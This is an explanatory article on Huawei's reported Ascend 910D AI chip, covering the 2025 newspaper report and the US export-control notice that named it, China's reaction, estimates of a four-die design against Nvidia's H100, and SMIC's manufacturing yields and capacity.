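# Huawei's Ascend 910D, the AI chip reported in 2025 as a rival to Nvidia's H100

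## How the chip became known: a newspaper report and a US notice

The Ascend 910D is an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Huawei was about to test the chip and hoped it would outperform the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. About two weeks later the US government listed the 910D among Chinese chips whose use could violate US export law.

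Very little else is certain. Huawei has published no specifications for a chip of this name and left it off the roadmap of future processors it released in September 2025. The figures in circulation come from unnamed sources, a patent and outside estimates.

### Background

An AI accelerator such as the H100 is very fast at multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in training or running an AI model. Its circuits sit on a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The finished product, called a package, may hold one die or several wired closely enough to work as one chip. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and feed them data, because a fast die with slow memory would spend much of its time idle.

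The amount of circuitry that fits on a die depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels in nanometres ("7 nm", "5 nm"). Yield is the share of manufactured dies or packages that work. When yield is low, there are fewer working chips and each one costs more.

Huawei designs chips and relies on other companies to make them. TSMC of Taiwan, the market leader, used to make its advanced chips. The US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software, which TSMC uses. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried in April 2025. Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced equipment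 and reportedly gets lower yields than TSMC, according to Lim's Fortune article *China's Huawei encroaches further on Nvidia's turf*.

The Ascend line began before that break and continued after it. According to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*, Huawei legally bought the original 910 from TSMC in 2019 and 2020. Its successor, the 910B, has one compute die, which does the arithmetic. The 910C combines two 910B processors in one package. Reuters' sources said that SMIC made some of the 910C's main components, and that at least some 910Cs contained silicon TSMC had made for another Chinese customer, Sophgo. The 910D was to come next.

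### The Wall Street Journal report

Liza Lin and Raffaele Huang published the Journal's story on 27 April 2025. They attributed its claims about the 910D to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The claims vary a good deal in strength and in number of sources.

The Journal's central claim was that Huawei had approached some Chinese technology companies about testing the chip's technical feasibility. Reuters repeated this the same day in *China's Huawei Technologies develops new AI chip, seeking to match Nvidia* (2025) but added no source of its own, so the many articles that followed trace back to the Journal's sources. Such testing comes before a customer can judge whether a chip is worth ordering, and those sources said that development was at an early stage.

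Huawei expected to receive its first batch of samples, presumably from its manufacturer, as early as late May. If that was the first batch, then by the Journal's own account Huawei had no working 910D when the story ran. Late May was also the optimistic end of the schedule.

The comparison with the H100 made the headlines, but it is the least supported claim. A single source told the Journal that Huawei hoped the 910D would be more powerful than the H100. This was a design target for a chip that nobody had yet switched on. "More powerful" is also ambiguous, because a chip can have faster peak arithmetic but worse memory, or be better at both and still train a model more slowly because its software is worse. The H100 was already an older chip. By April 2025 Nvidia's flagship was the B200, which US rules also kept out of China.

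The Journal's sources gave two details of the design. The 910D joined more dies in one package than its predecessors, and it was less power-efficient than the H100. These fit together well. A company that cannot get a better process node can still raise the performance of a package by putting more silicon into it, but every added die draws its own power. A chip built this way could beat the H100 per package and lose to it per watt. (Later accounts specified four dies.)

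Neither company filled in the gaps. Huawei did not immediately respond to Reuters or to Fortune, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Some retellings of the Journal's cautious story wrongly said that Huawei was about to begin mass shipments of the 910D. Six days before the Journal's article, Reuters had reported that Huawei planned to begin mass shipments of a different chip, the 910C, as early as May, and that some had already shipped. Reuters repeated that plan in its summary of the Journal's story, directly after the sentence about 910D samples, which made the two chips easy to confuse. New Electronics' *Huawei to start testing Ascend 910D AI chips next month* attributes the mass shipments to the 910D and cites the Journal as the source. LatestLY's *Huawei Ascend 910D* (2025) makes the same mistake. Jackson's *Huawei Challenges NVIDIA in China with New AI Chip* (2025) makes a smaller error,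 saying that Huawei would ship samples to technology companies in late May, which would mean that the chips already existed.

Huawei was due to deliver 910Cs in volume to customers in the same few weeks that it was due to receive the first few 910Ds to examine. The Journal's figure for 2025 deliveries, more than 800,000 chips, covered only the 910B and 910C, as New Electronics also reported. Claims that the 910D was in mass production in May 2025 almost certainly come from confusing it with the 910C.

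### The US notice of 13 May 2025

The name appeared publicly for a second time in guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to ration American AI chips by country, and issued three guidance documents. One of them, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), deals with Chinese chips and includes an "illustrative list" of three: the 910B, 910C and 910D.

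General Prohibition 10 is an old rule. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, use, store, transport, finance or service an item that is subject to US export regulations while knowing that a violation of those regulations has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. It works somewhat like a ban on handling stolen goods. What needs explaining is how a chip that a Chinese company designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese customer buys could come under it at all. BIS argues as follows:

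1. A company with its headquarters in China has designed a chip that meets the technical parameters of 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips in the US control list.
2. The designer probably used American software or technology, or the factory probably used equipment that derives from American technology, or both. Under the so-called foreign direct product rules, this brings the chip within US jurisdiction wherever the factory stands.
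3. The companies involved therefore probably needed US licences: to pass the design files to the factory, to pass the finished chips back, and for any transaction that involved certain blacklisted firms.
4. Unless they obtained those licences, they probably violated the regulations in designing or producing the chip.
5. Anyone who now uses the chip, or deals in it in the other ways GP10 covers, without permission from BIS risks violating GP10 as well.

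Three of the five steps include the word "probably" because BIS itself writes of what is likely and of "a high probability". That is enough for the argument, because "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, as Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer and former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*. By publishing its view that a violation is highly probable, BIS makes everyone aware of it. A buyer can no longer plead ignorance and has to show that the licences exist. BIS therefore advises companies to confirm with their supplier, before dealing with such a chip, that both the design transfer and the chip transfer were authorised. Since BIS does not generally grant 3A090 licences for China, few suppliers could give that confirmation.

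BIS had mostly applied GP10 to companies that reported their own past violations. But in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of US controls, which put mechanics and fuel suppliers worldwide on notice. Lichtenbaum sees the same method in the chip guidance. The comparison fits the 910D less well than the other Ascend chips. The listed aircraft had already made their flights, and the Commerce Department was already investigating how a TSMC chip had ended up inside a 910B. For the 910D, officials had only a general inference about how Chinese chips are made.

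The 3A090 threshold is based on processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no figure for it in the guidance and refers readers to the regulations. The first version, from October 2022, cut China off from chips such as the H100. Nvidia responded with models that stayed below the limits, and BIS tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS placed the 910D above the threshold by listing it, but published no measurement or specification to support that.

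Violators could face imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, which would cut a company off from American goods. BIS makes one exception and will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, "such as destructive testing", to find out what an individual chip can do. Tom's Hardware told its readers that even research use could bring legal consequences. That is true for a university that trains models on Ascend chips, but the exception covers a laboratory that cuts one open to study it. If a 910D ever reached a teardown firm outside China, this guidance would not prevent the firm from publishing what was inside.

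It is less clear how far the guidance reaches beyond buyers and users. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), BIS did not issue it as a regulation, but it still gives exporters "knowledge", and BIS regards GP10 as extending to banks that support a transaction. The law firm Freshfields said the guidance might also affect logistics providers and academic institutions. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials went further in meetings with industry, saying that supplying any component for a server that contains a listed chip, or updating software that supports the chip, would raise a GP10 problem. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear. The objection seems a good one, because a firm that sells a power supply for a server is arguably neither using nor servicing the server's processor.

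### What the listing proves about the 910D

The first two entries in the list are "Huawei Ascend 910B" and "Huawei Ascend 910C", but the third is "Huawei Ascent 910D". "Ascent" is surely a typing error, and the law firm Akin Gump corrected it without comment in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The error suggests that nobody copied the name from a product document.

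BIS published the list on 13 May, at least a week before the earliest date on which the Journal's sources expected Huawei to receive samples. The listing therefore shows that US officials expected the chip, but not that it was on sale or even existed. The guidance also gives no source for the name, which the Journal had printed sixteen days earlier. Officials may have had their own intelligence, or they may have taken the name from the Journal. Since it is unclear which, the notice can't be counted as independent confirmation of the Journal's report.

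BIS had reason to include a chip that might not exist yet, because GP10 covers violations that are "about to occur" and a warning works best before customers have placed orders.

### The rewording and China's response

The guidance was more careful than the press release that announced it. In the original release of 13 May, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, and Chen, in *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's secretive Ascend AI chips*, and many others repeated the phrase. BIS replaced that wording within days, and Akin Gump recorded the updated release on 16 May. The version now on the agency's website, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using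 Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

This looks like a correction of tone, since the guidance document opens with the milder language but keeps the presumption against the three chips. Lawyers continued to read it strictly after the change. Crowell & Moring's client alert of 19 May, *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), described the three Ascend chips as prohibited for all persons, American or not. That is a sensible working rule for a cautious client, but it is stricter than the guidance, which is worded in terms of presumptions and risks.

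Beijing objected to both versions. On 15 May a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, He Yongqian, called the announcement "unilateral coercion" on "baseless pretexts", according to the ministry's transcript (MOFCOM, 2025). A day later the foreign ministry demanded that Washington stop suppressing Chinese technology firms, according to the state news agency (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry*, 2025). On 19 May the Commerce Ministry said that the rewording had not changed the substance, according to the state broadcaster (CGTN, *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, 2025). It complained in particular that the US was trying to interfere with how Chinese firms use Chinese chips inside China. That is a fair description of the guidance as worded, since BIS addresses persons "in the United States and abroad"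 and counts transfers within China among the acts that need a licence.

Two days later the ministry went further, warning that any organisation or individual that implements the US measures, or helps to, may be legally liable in China, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025). Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, quoted the ministry as naming the anti-foreign sanctions law. A multinational with business in both countries therefore faced possible penalties in the US for using an Ascend chip and in China for refusing to use one in order to comply with the US measures. Earlier in May, at talks in Geneva, the US had agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China had agreed to cut its own to 10%. Beijing said that the chip guidance undermined that agreement.

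The subject had also become sensitive outside the US and China. That week, on 19 May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Ascend chips would power a national AI programme. The minister's office later withdrew the remarks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025). Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. It is not publicly known whether the US notice caused the withdrawal, though the timing makes it plausible.

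### The notice since then

BIS wrote that it would update the list "as needed", but no updated list appears to have come out by early December 2026. No public penalty for using an Ascend chip has come to light either, though this is weak evidence of inactivity because warnings to individual companies and open investigations usually leave no public trace. In its 2026 review, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier still described the Ascend guidance as BIS having flagged a risk of potential violations.

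The legal basis for the guidance remains in place after a large revision of the rules around it. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad, which is the reverse of the Ascend problem. But as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and step 2 of the argument against the Ascend chips depends on that rule.

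The 910D's place on the list may matter less than it seems, because BIS states that the list is not exhaustive and that the same reasoning applies to any Chinese chip that meets the 3A090 parameters. If Huawei finished the design and sold it under another name, the new name would not protect a buyer.

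## The reported four-die design measured against the H100

"More powerful than the H100" could refer to peak arithmetic, memory, speed on real work, or speed per watt. Peak arithmetic is the number of operations per second the circuits could perform if data always arrived on time. Memory size limits how large a model the chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is the speed at which the dies can read that memory. Customers care more about speed on real work, which is always below the peak, and about speed per watt, which affects the electricity bill.

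Doubling the number of dies in a package almost automatically doubles peak arithmetic throughput, and it also doubles memory if Huawei adds memory stacks in proportion. Speed on real workloads less than doubles, and speed per watt does not improve.

### The H100 and the 910C on paper

| | H100 (SXM version) | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in BF16, dense | 989 TFLOPS | 752 to 800 TFLOPS |
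| Peak speed in BF16, sparse | 1,979 TFLOPS | none quoted |
| Memory | 80 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Power | up to 700 W | probably about 700 W |

BF16 is a 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. NVIDIA's specifications list the H100's BF16 speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, with an asterisk because this is the sparse figure. The chip can skip half the values in a table if they are zeros in a regular pattern. This doubles the speed of the matrix circuits, according to NVIDIA's description of the architecture. Most models do not have zeros in that pattern unless their developers put them there, so the dense figure of 989.5 TFLOPS, which leaves out this speedup, is fairer. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the dense figure in its comparison of Huawei's and NVIDIA's chips.

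Huawei's figures for the 910C differ slightly. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a Huawei keynote, gave up to 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 chips, or 781 TFLOPS each. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, identify that total as dense BF16. The first version of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on the same system, gave 376 TFLOPS per die and 752 per package. The current version omits those numbers, but its benchmark tables list 5,655 tokens (word fragments) per second and 3.76 tokens per second per TFLOPS, which implies 1,504 TFLOPS in an 8-bit format and therefore 752 in a 16-bit one.

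Peak speed is calculated rather than measured, and CSET does this by multiplying the number of cores by 8,704 operations per core per cycle and by the clock speed. Each 910C die has 24 matrix cores. At 1.8 GHz, the clock speed CSET lists for two models of the 910B, the result is 376 TFLOPS per die, which matches the paper's figure. The higher figures of 780 and 800 probably reflect rounding or a slightly faster clock.

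Some early coverage made the gap look far wider than it is. After the Journal's story, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend AI 910D processor designed to take on Nvidia's Blackwell* compared 780 TFLOPS for the 910C with "around 2,000" for the H100, and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign the chip's internal architecture and possibly add dies. But this compared a dense figure for the 910C with a sparse one for the H100. Using dense figures for both, the 910C has 79% of the H100's peak speed, rather than the 39% the article's figures imply. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, put the 910C at up to 800 TFLOPS and called that about the same as an H100, which slightly understates the gap.

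### Where the four dies come from

The Journal's sources did not say how many dies the 910D had. The four-die figure began as an industry rumour. Zafar, in *Huawei’s New AI Chips Could Work With NVIDIA’s Chips*, relays a version from Chinese social media in which Huawei joins four dies to make a chip that could beat the H100, with shipments starting by the second quarter of 2026. Huawei has announced none of this, so the rumour deserves little weight by itself.

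In June 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Patent reveals Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs* reported that Huawei had filed a patent for a processor made of four linked chiplets, or dies that share a package. The patent does not name the 910D. Tom's Hardware connected the two partly because it had been hearing about a four-die 910D since April, so the patent does not independently confirm that rumour. It is good evidence that Huawei was working on four-die packages, but weaker evidence that the 910D was one.

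Other outlets added little to the Tom's Hardware article. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Quad-Chiplet 910D Reportedly Takes Shape with Advanced Packaging to Challenge NVIDIA* (2025) summarised it. IBTimes UK also reported that Huawei had filed the patent with China's intellectual property office, and cautioned that a filing discloses a design but does not confirm that a working chip exists. None of these articles gives a patent number, so their accounts of the patent are hard to check.

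The patent's most interesting feature is how the dies connect. In most AI chips, the compute dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, says this is usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. An interposer has to extend under everything it connects, so a larger package needs a larger interposer. A bridge is a much smaller piece of silicon that sits under the facing edges of two dies and carries only the wires between them. Cheaper material supports the rest of the package.

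Bridges save silicon, but the manufacturer has to position each one very precisely, and only neighbouring dies get a direct link. If the four dies form a square, data moving between opposite corners must pass through a third die or take a longer path. Tom's Hardware thought the patent showed bridges between the compute dies, similar to those TSMC and Intel use, and guessed that the memory might still need something like an interposer.

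Tom's Hardware also estimated the silicon area of such a chip, and warned that it could not confirm the result. It started from a believed size of 665 mm² for the 910B's die and assumed four memory stacks of 85 mm² for each die:

- Compute: 4 × 665 mm² = 2,660 mm²
- Memory: 16 × 85 mm² = 1,360 mm²
- Total: 4,020 mm²

The total is nearly five times the 858 mm² maximum that a lithography machine can expose at once. This is an outsider's estimate for a chip built from old dies, and it leaves out the gaps between the dies and any separate I/O dies, so a real package would be larger. TSMC planned to bring packages of about this size into volume production in 2026.

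The H100 has a single compute die, which cannot exceed 858 mm². A four-die 910D would therefore need at least three times as much compute silicon to beat it.

### Peak arithmetic and memory with four dies

Suppose that the 910D is simply four 910C dies in one package. No source has confirmed this, and Huawei may have planned a new die, but it is the simplest reading of the reports. With about 390 TFLOPS per die in dense BF16, the sum is:

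- Nominal total: 4 × 390 = 1,560 TFLOPS
- Against the H100's dense figure: 1,560 ÷ 989 = 1.58
- Against the H100's sparse figure: 1,560 ÷ 1,979 = 0.79

The four-die package's nominal speed falls short of the H100's sparse figure, but on the dense figures it needs only 989 ÷ 1,560, or 63%, of that speed to match the H100's peak. Because the H100 doesn't reach its own peak either, the 910D would have to achieve only 63% of whatever fraction of peak the H100 achieves on the same job. That is a comfortable margin, and it makes Huawei's reported hope look realistic on this measure.

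The margin is a little smaller than it looks because the two companies count TFLOPS differently. Nvidia's figure covers only its matrix circuits, which it calls Tensor Cores. Since the 910B, Huawei has also counted its vector units, which handle simpler element-by-element work. These contribute about 40 of the 910B's 400 TFLOPS, according to CSET. Removing the same tenth from the four-die package's total reduces its lead over the H100 to about 1.4 to 1.

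The number format makes a bigger difference. The H100 can also calculate in FP8, an 8-bit format, at 1,979 TFLOPS dense, but the 910C's dies have no FP8 circuits. A developer who wanted to train a model in FP8 would have to use a 16-bit format on the Ascend chip, and four dies reach only 79% of the H100's FP8 speed in that format. For inference, which means running a finished model, the developer can convert the model to INT8, an 8-bit integer format that the 910C supports at twice its 16-bit speed. The hypothetical four-die chip would then again be about 1.58 times as fast as the H100.

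Memory would be the 910D's clearest advantage over the H100 if Huawei could fit enough of it. CSET's figures for the 910B imply 16 GB and about 400 GB/s per memory stack, and the 910C has eight such stacks. The area estimate assumes sixteen for the 910D, which would give 256 GB and about 6.4 TB/s, or 3.2 times the H100's capacity and 1.9 times its bandwidth, but none of the reports describes the chip's memory. It would need nine stacks to exceed the H100's bandwidth. With only eight, its four dies would have to share the bandwidth that two dies share in the 910C, and would often sit idle waiting for data.

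### Speed on real work

According to reports in early 2025, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found that a 910C ran inference at 60% of an H100's speed. The Tom's Hardware article *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* said that the chip had exceeded expectations and that hand-tuning its low-level software could make it faster.

The figure's origin is unclear. Qi, writing in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, traced it to an article on the Chinese app WeChat and gave it as "up to" 60%. According to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the DeepSeek reports have since been deleted.

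If the finding is accurate, the 910D's potential lead over the H100 is much smaller than the peak figures imply. Doubling the number of dies would give at most 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 times the H100's speed. The package would have to keep 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of that speed to match the H100, so losing a fifth of it to overheads would leave the 910D slower.

The CloudMatrix384 paper has better-documented results, and they favour Huawei. It compares the speed per chip of 256 910Cs running the DeepSeek-R1 model with published results for H100s. The 910C processed prompts at 5,655 tokens per second against the H100's 6,288, and generated answers at 1,943 against 2,172, both about 90% of the H100's speed. On that basis, four dies would reach up to 1.8 times the H100's speed, and would need only 56% of that total to match it.

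The 90% figure probably overstates the 910C's performance somewhat. Huawei was testing its own chip, with software tuned for this one model and an unusually fast network between the chips. The H100 figures came from another team's setup, which handled 128 requests per chip at a time in the answer-generation test, compared with 96 for Huawei's. An ordinary customer would probably have seen between 60% and 90%, which would put four dies at 1.2 to 1.8 times the performance of an H100 if they scaled perfectly.

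Neither result covers training, which is harder. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and every fault delays it. In its article on the 60% figure, Tom's Hardware quoted the engineer Yuchen Jin as calling long-term training reliability a critical weakness of Chinese processors. Adding dies to a package does not improve reliability, since each die is another part that can fail.

### Links and software

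Four dies work at full speed only if each has its data close by. According to the first version of the CloudMatrix384 paper, the link between the 910C's two dies carries 540 GB/s, about a third of the 1.6 TB/s at which each die can read its own memory. A die that often needs data from the other die's memory will spend time waiting. With four dies, a larger share of the data is in another die's memory, and more traffic shares the links. The bridges in the patent might have been meant to fix this, but no published figure gives their speed.

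Huawei's engineers mostly avoid the problem by treating the dies as separate chips. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, they ran the 160 packages that generated answers as 320 workers, one per die. Four dies would scale well this way because each would serve its own share of the requests. The 910D would then behave much like two 910Cs in one package. It would count as more powerful than an H100 per package, but a data centre could get nearly the same result by buying twice as many 910Cs.

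Software has long held the Ascend line back. XPU.pub cites a Financial Times report that users found the 910 and its successors unsatisfactory and mainly blamed the software. In 2026, Epoch AI still considered Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's and expected the chips to perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

The chip's hardware does not seem to be the cause of that weakness. In the CloudMatrix384 tests, a single 910C die reached 65.4% of its peak arithmetic speed on one demanding step of the DeepSeek model, while Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, reached 66.7%. On a step limited by memory, the figures were 84.1% and 89.6%. Overlapping communication with calculation sped up prompt processing by 23% to 31% on the same hardware. Customers with help from Huawei's engineers can get close to Nvidia's efficiency, but most have to rely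 on the standard software.

### Power and heat

Any power estimate for the 910D has to start from the 910C, whose own power figure is uncertain. EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910C*, a third-party database page, lists 700 W and attributes it to the manufacturer. But the page also lists four memory stacks for the chip, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists eight, so the database page's details need some caution.

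If the two-die Ascend 910C draws 700 W, a 910D with four dies and twice the memory would draw about 1,400 W, twice as much as an H100. It would deliver 1.1 TFLOPS per watt in dense BF16, compared with 1.4 for the H100. This fits The Wall Street Journal's report that the 910D was less power-efficient.

The true power draw could well be higher. Lockwood's overview of the Ascend line lists a 2026 Huawei accelerator card that delivers 425 TFLOPS in BF16 and draws just under 600 W. At that rate, 1,560 TFLOPS would take about 2,200 W, though Huawei designed that card mainly for lower-precision formats. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's 384-chip machine is also inefficient, needing 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system built from chips newer than the H100. They did not think this would hold Huawei back much in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced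 chips are scarce.

Heat is a more immediate problem than the electricity bill. A 1,400 W package needs strong liquid cooling, and its dies warm each other. The usual remedy is to lower the clock speed, which reduces peak arithmetic in the same proportion. At 85% of full speed, the four dies would still have 1,326 TFLOPS, or 1.34 times the H100's dense figure. Their power would fall to about 1,190 W, or ideally to about 860 W if the voltage were also lowered, which slower circuits allow. On the 60% inference figure, however, the same cut in speed would leave the two chips about level before any other losses.

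Architects' Tech Alliance's *How Huawei's Ascend 910D Stacks Up Against Global AI Chip Rivals* gives the 910D 320 TFLOPS at 350 W, which would make it less than half as fast as the 910C and contradicts the Journal's account of a power-hungry chip. The 320 TFLOPS figure is probably reused from an earlier chip, since CSET gives it as the top speed of the original Ascend 910 of 2019, and TrendForce (2025) relayed it for the 910C.

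## What SMIC's output and the memory supply would allow

A faster package helps the customer who buys it. Whether it also gives China more computing power depends on what else Huawei could have made from the same parts. There is a simple argument that a four-die 910D would add nothing:

1. A four-die package uses twice as many compute dies as a 910C and, if Huawei scales the memory to match, twice as many memory stacks.
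2. Both are scarce in China.
3. So the design raises the speed of each package without raising China's total computing power.

One million working dies, at about 390 TFLOPS each in dense BF16, would make 500,000 two-die packages or 250,000 four-die packages. Either way, the total is 390 million TFLOPS, about as much as 394,000 H100s. In a similar calculation for the 910D, Zafar got fewer than 400,000 packages from 1.5 million dies. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on how scarce dies and memory are, and on whether a package with more dies needs more memory.

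### Why SMIC is still at 7 nm

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a wafer. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about fourteen times as long. Controls on DUV machines are looser. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Dutch manufacturer ASML is still allowed to sell China a DUV model that can make 7 nm-class chips.

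A single DUV exposure cannot draw the smallest features, so SMIC prints a coarse set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin lines for each thick one, and repeating the process leaves four. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined cross-sections of a Huawei phone chip and inferred that SMIC had used this process to turn lines printed 128 nm apart into transistor fins 32 nm apart. Each round adds steps and chances for misalignment, which raises both the cost of the chips and the share that fail.

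SMIC has taken this approach through three versions of its 7 nm-class process. N+1 was shipping by mid-2022, N+2 appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2023, and N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030 phone chip in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. But N6 is several generations old, and TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, reaches about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

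The 910D probably could not have used N+3. Huawei expected samples in May 2025, about half a year before the first N+3 phone chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, and one of the firm's analysts expected "significant yield challenges", according to 3DTested. The 910D would therefore probably have needed N+2 or dies that TSMC had already made.

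### What is known about yield

The reported figures for Ascend yields all come from unnamed sources or analysts:

- November 2024: 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C, from Reuters' sources, as relayed in Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024).
- February 2025: nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year earlier, with a target of 60%. This is a Financial Times report that TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarises.
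- Later in 2025: a Morgan Stanley forecast of 30% by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

The first two figures could describe the same die, one as the share of dies that work and the other as the share of two-die packages that work. If half of all dies work and a factory pairs them without testing, a quarter of the pairs will work, which is not far from the 20% reported for the 910C. But manufacturers normally test dies before packaging them, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

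CSET looked for signs of manufacturing trouble in Huawei's documents. The original 910 had 30 to 32 active cores, while the 910B had 20 to 25. CSET suggested that Huawei might have kept a 32-core die and switched off faulty cores, or might have designed a smaller die to get more from each wafer. As an illustration, CSET calculated that removing six cores from the 910's die would raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131.

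Photographs of the dies fit neither explanation well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the 910B's die is 46% larger than the 910's and appears to have 25 cores. So Huawei did not save any space, and the 910B probably never had 32 cores. The yield explanation could still hold in a weaker form, since selling models with 20 or 24 active cores lets Huawei use dies on which a few cores have failed. CSET also assumed that SMIC made these chips. If TSMC made most of them, we can infer little about SMIC's yield from the number of active cores.

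### From wafer to working package

A standard formula shows why large dies are expensive on an immature process. If defects land at random and any defect ruins a die, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in cm² and D is the number of defects per cm². The example below uses D = 0.14. This is an illustrative assumption, chosen because it gives a 665 mm² die about the yield in the Financial Times report, and not a measurement of SMIC's process.

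| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 39% | 57% |
| Working dies | about 31 | about 82 |
| Working silicon | about 21,000 mm² | about 32,700 mm² |

With the larger die, one wafer provides enough dies for seven four-die packages, with three left over, or for fifteen 910Cs. The same wafer would provide nearly 370 working phone processors the size of the Kirin 9030, which is about 140 mm². This helps explain why SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues attribute that choice to phone chips being better business.

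The smaller die gives roughly 55% more usable silicon per wafer, a much bigger gain than Huawei could get by rearranging 665 mm² dies into larger packages. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise presents smaller dies with advanced packaging as China's way to get reasonable yields and large volumes. Epoch AI thinks yield is also the likely reason Huawei chose dies of about 400 mm² for its 2026 chips.

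The formula underestimates yield in one respect, because a die with one bad core may still be sold. It also assumes that the factory tests each die before assembly. Without testing, all four large dies would work in only 2.4% of packages.

Packaging adds its own losses. Suppose that each die has a 95% chance of surviving attachment, and that one failure ruins the whole package. A million good dies then give:

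- Two dies per package: 0.95² = 90%, or about 451,000 working packages containing 902,000 dies
- Four dies per package: 0.95⁴ = 81%, or about 204,000 working packages containing 815,000 dies

So the four-die design would lower China's total by about a tenth. The loss could be larger, since every memory stack is another part that can fail. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages survive assembly. If the risk grows with the number of parts, a package with twice as many would survive 64% of the time, lowering the total by a fifth. Each failure would waste up to four good dies and sixteen memory stacks.

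### How many wafers SMIC has

Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by a factor of two or more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity for 7 nm and better would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites the Japanese newspaper's sources as putting the whole country's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS estimated China's capacity for everything from 28 nm down at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware inferred from this that SMIC's 7 nm lines must produce considerably less. The lower figures look more likely, since two separate sources support them.

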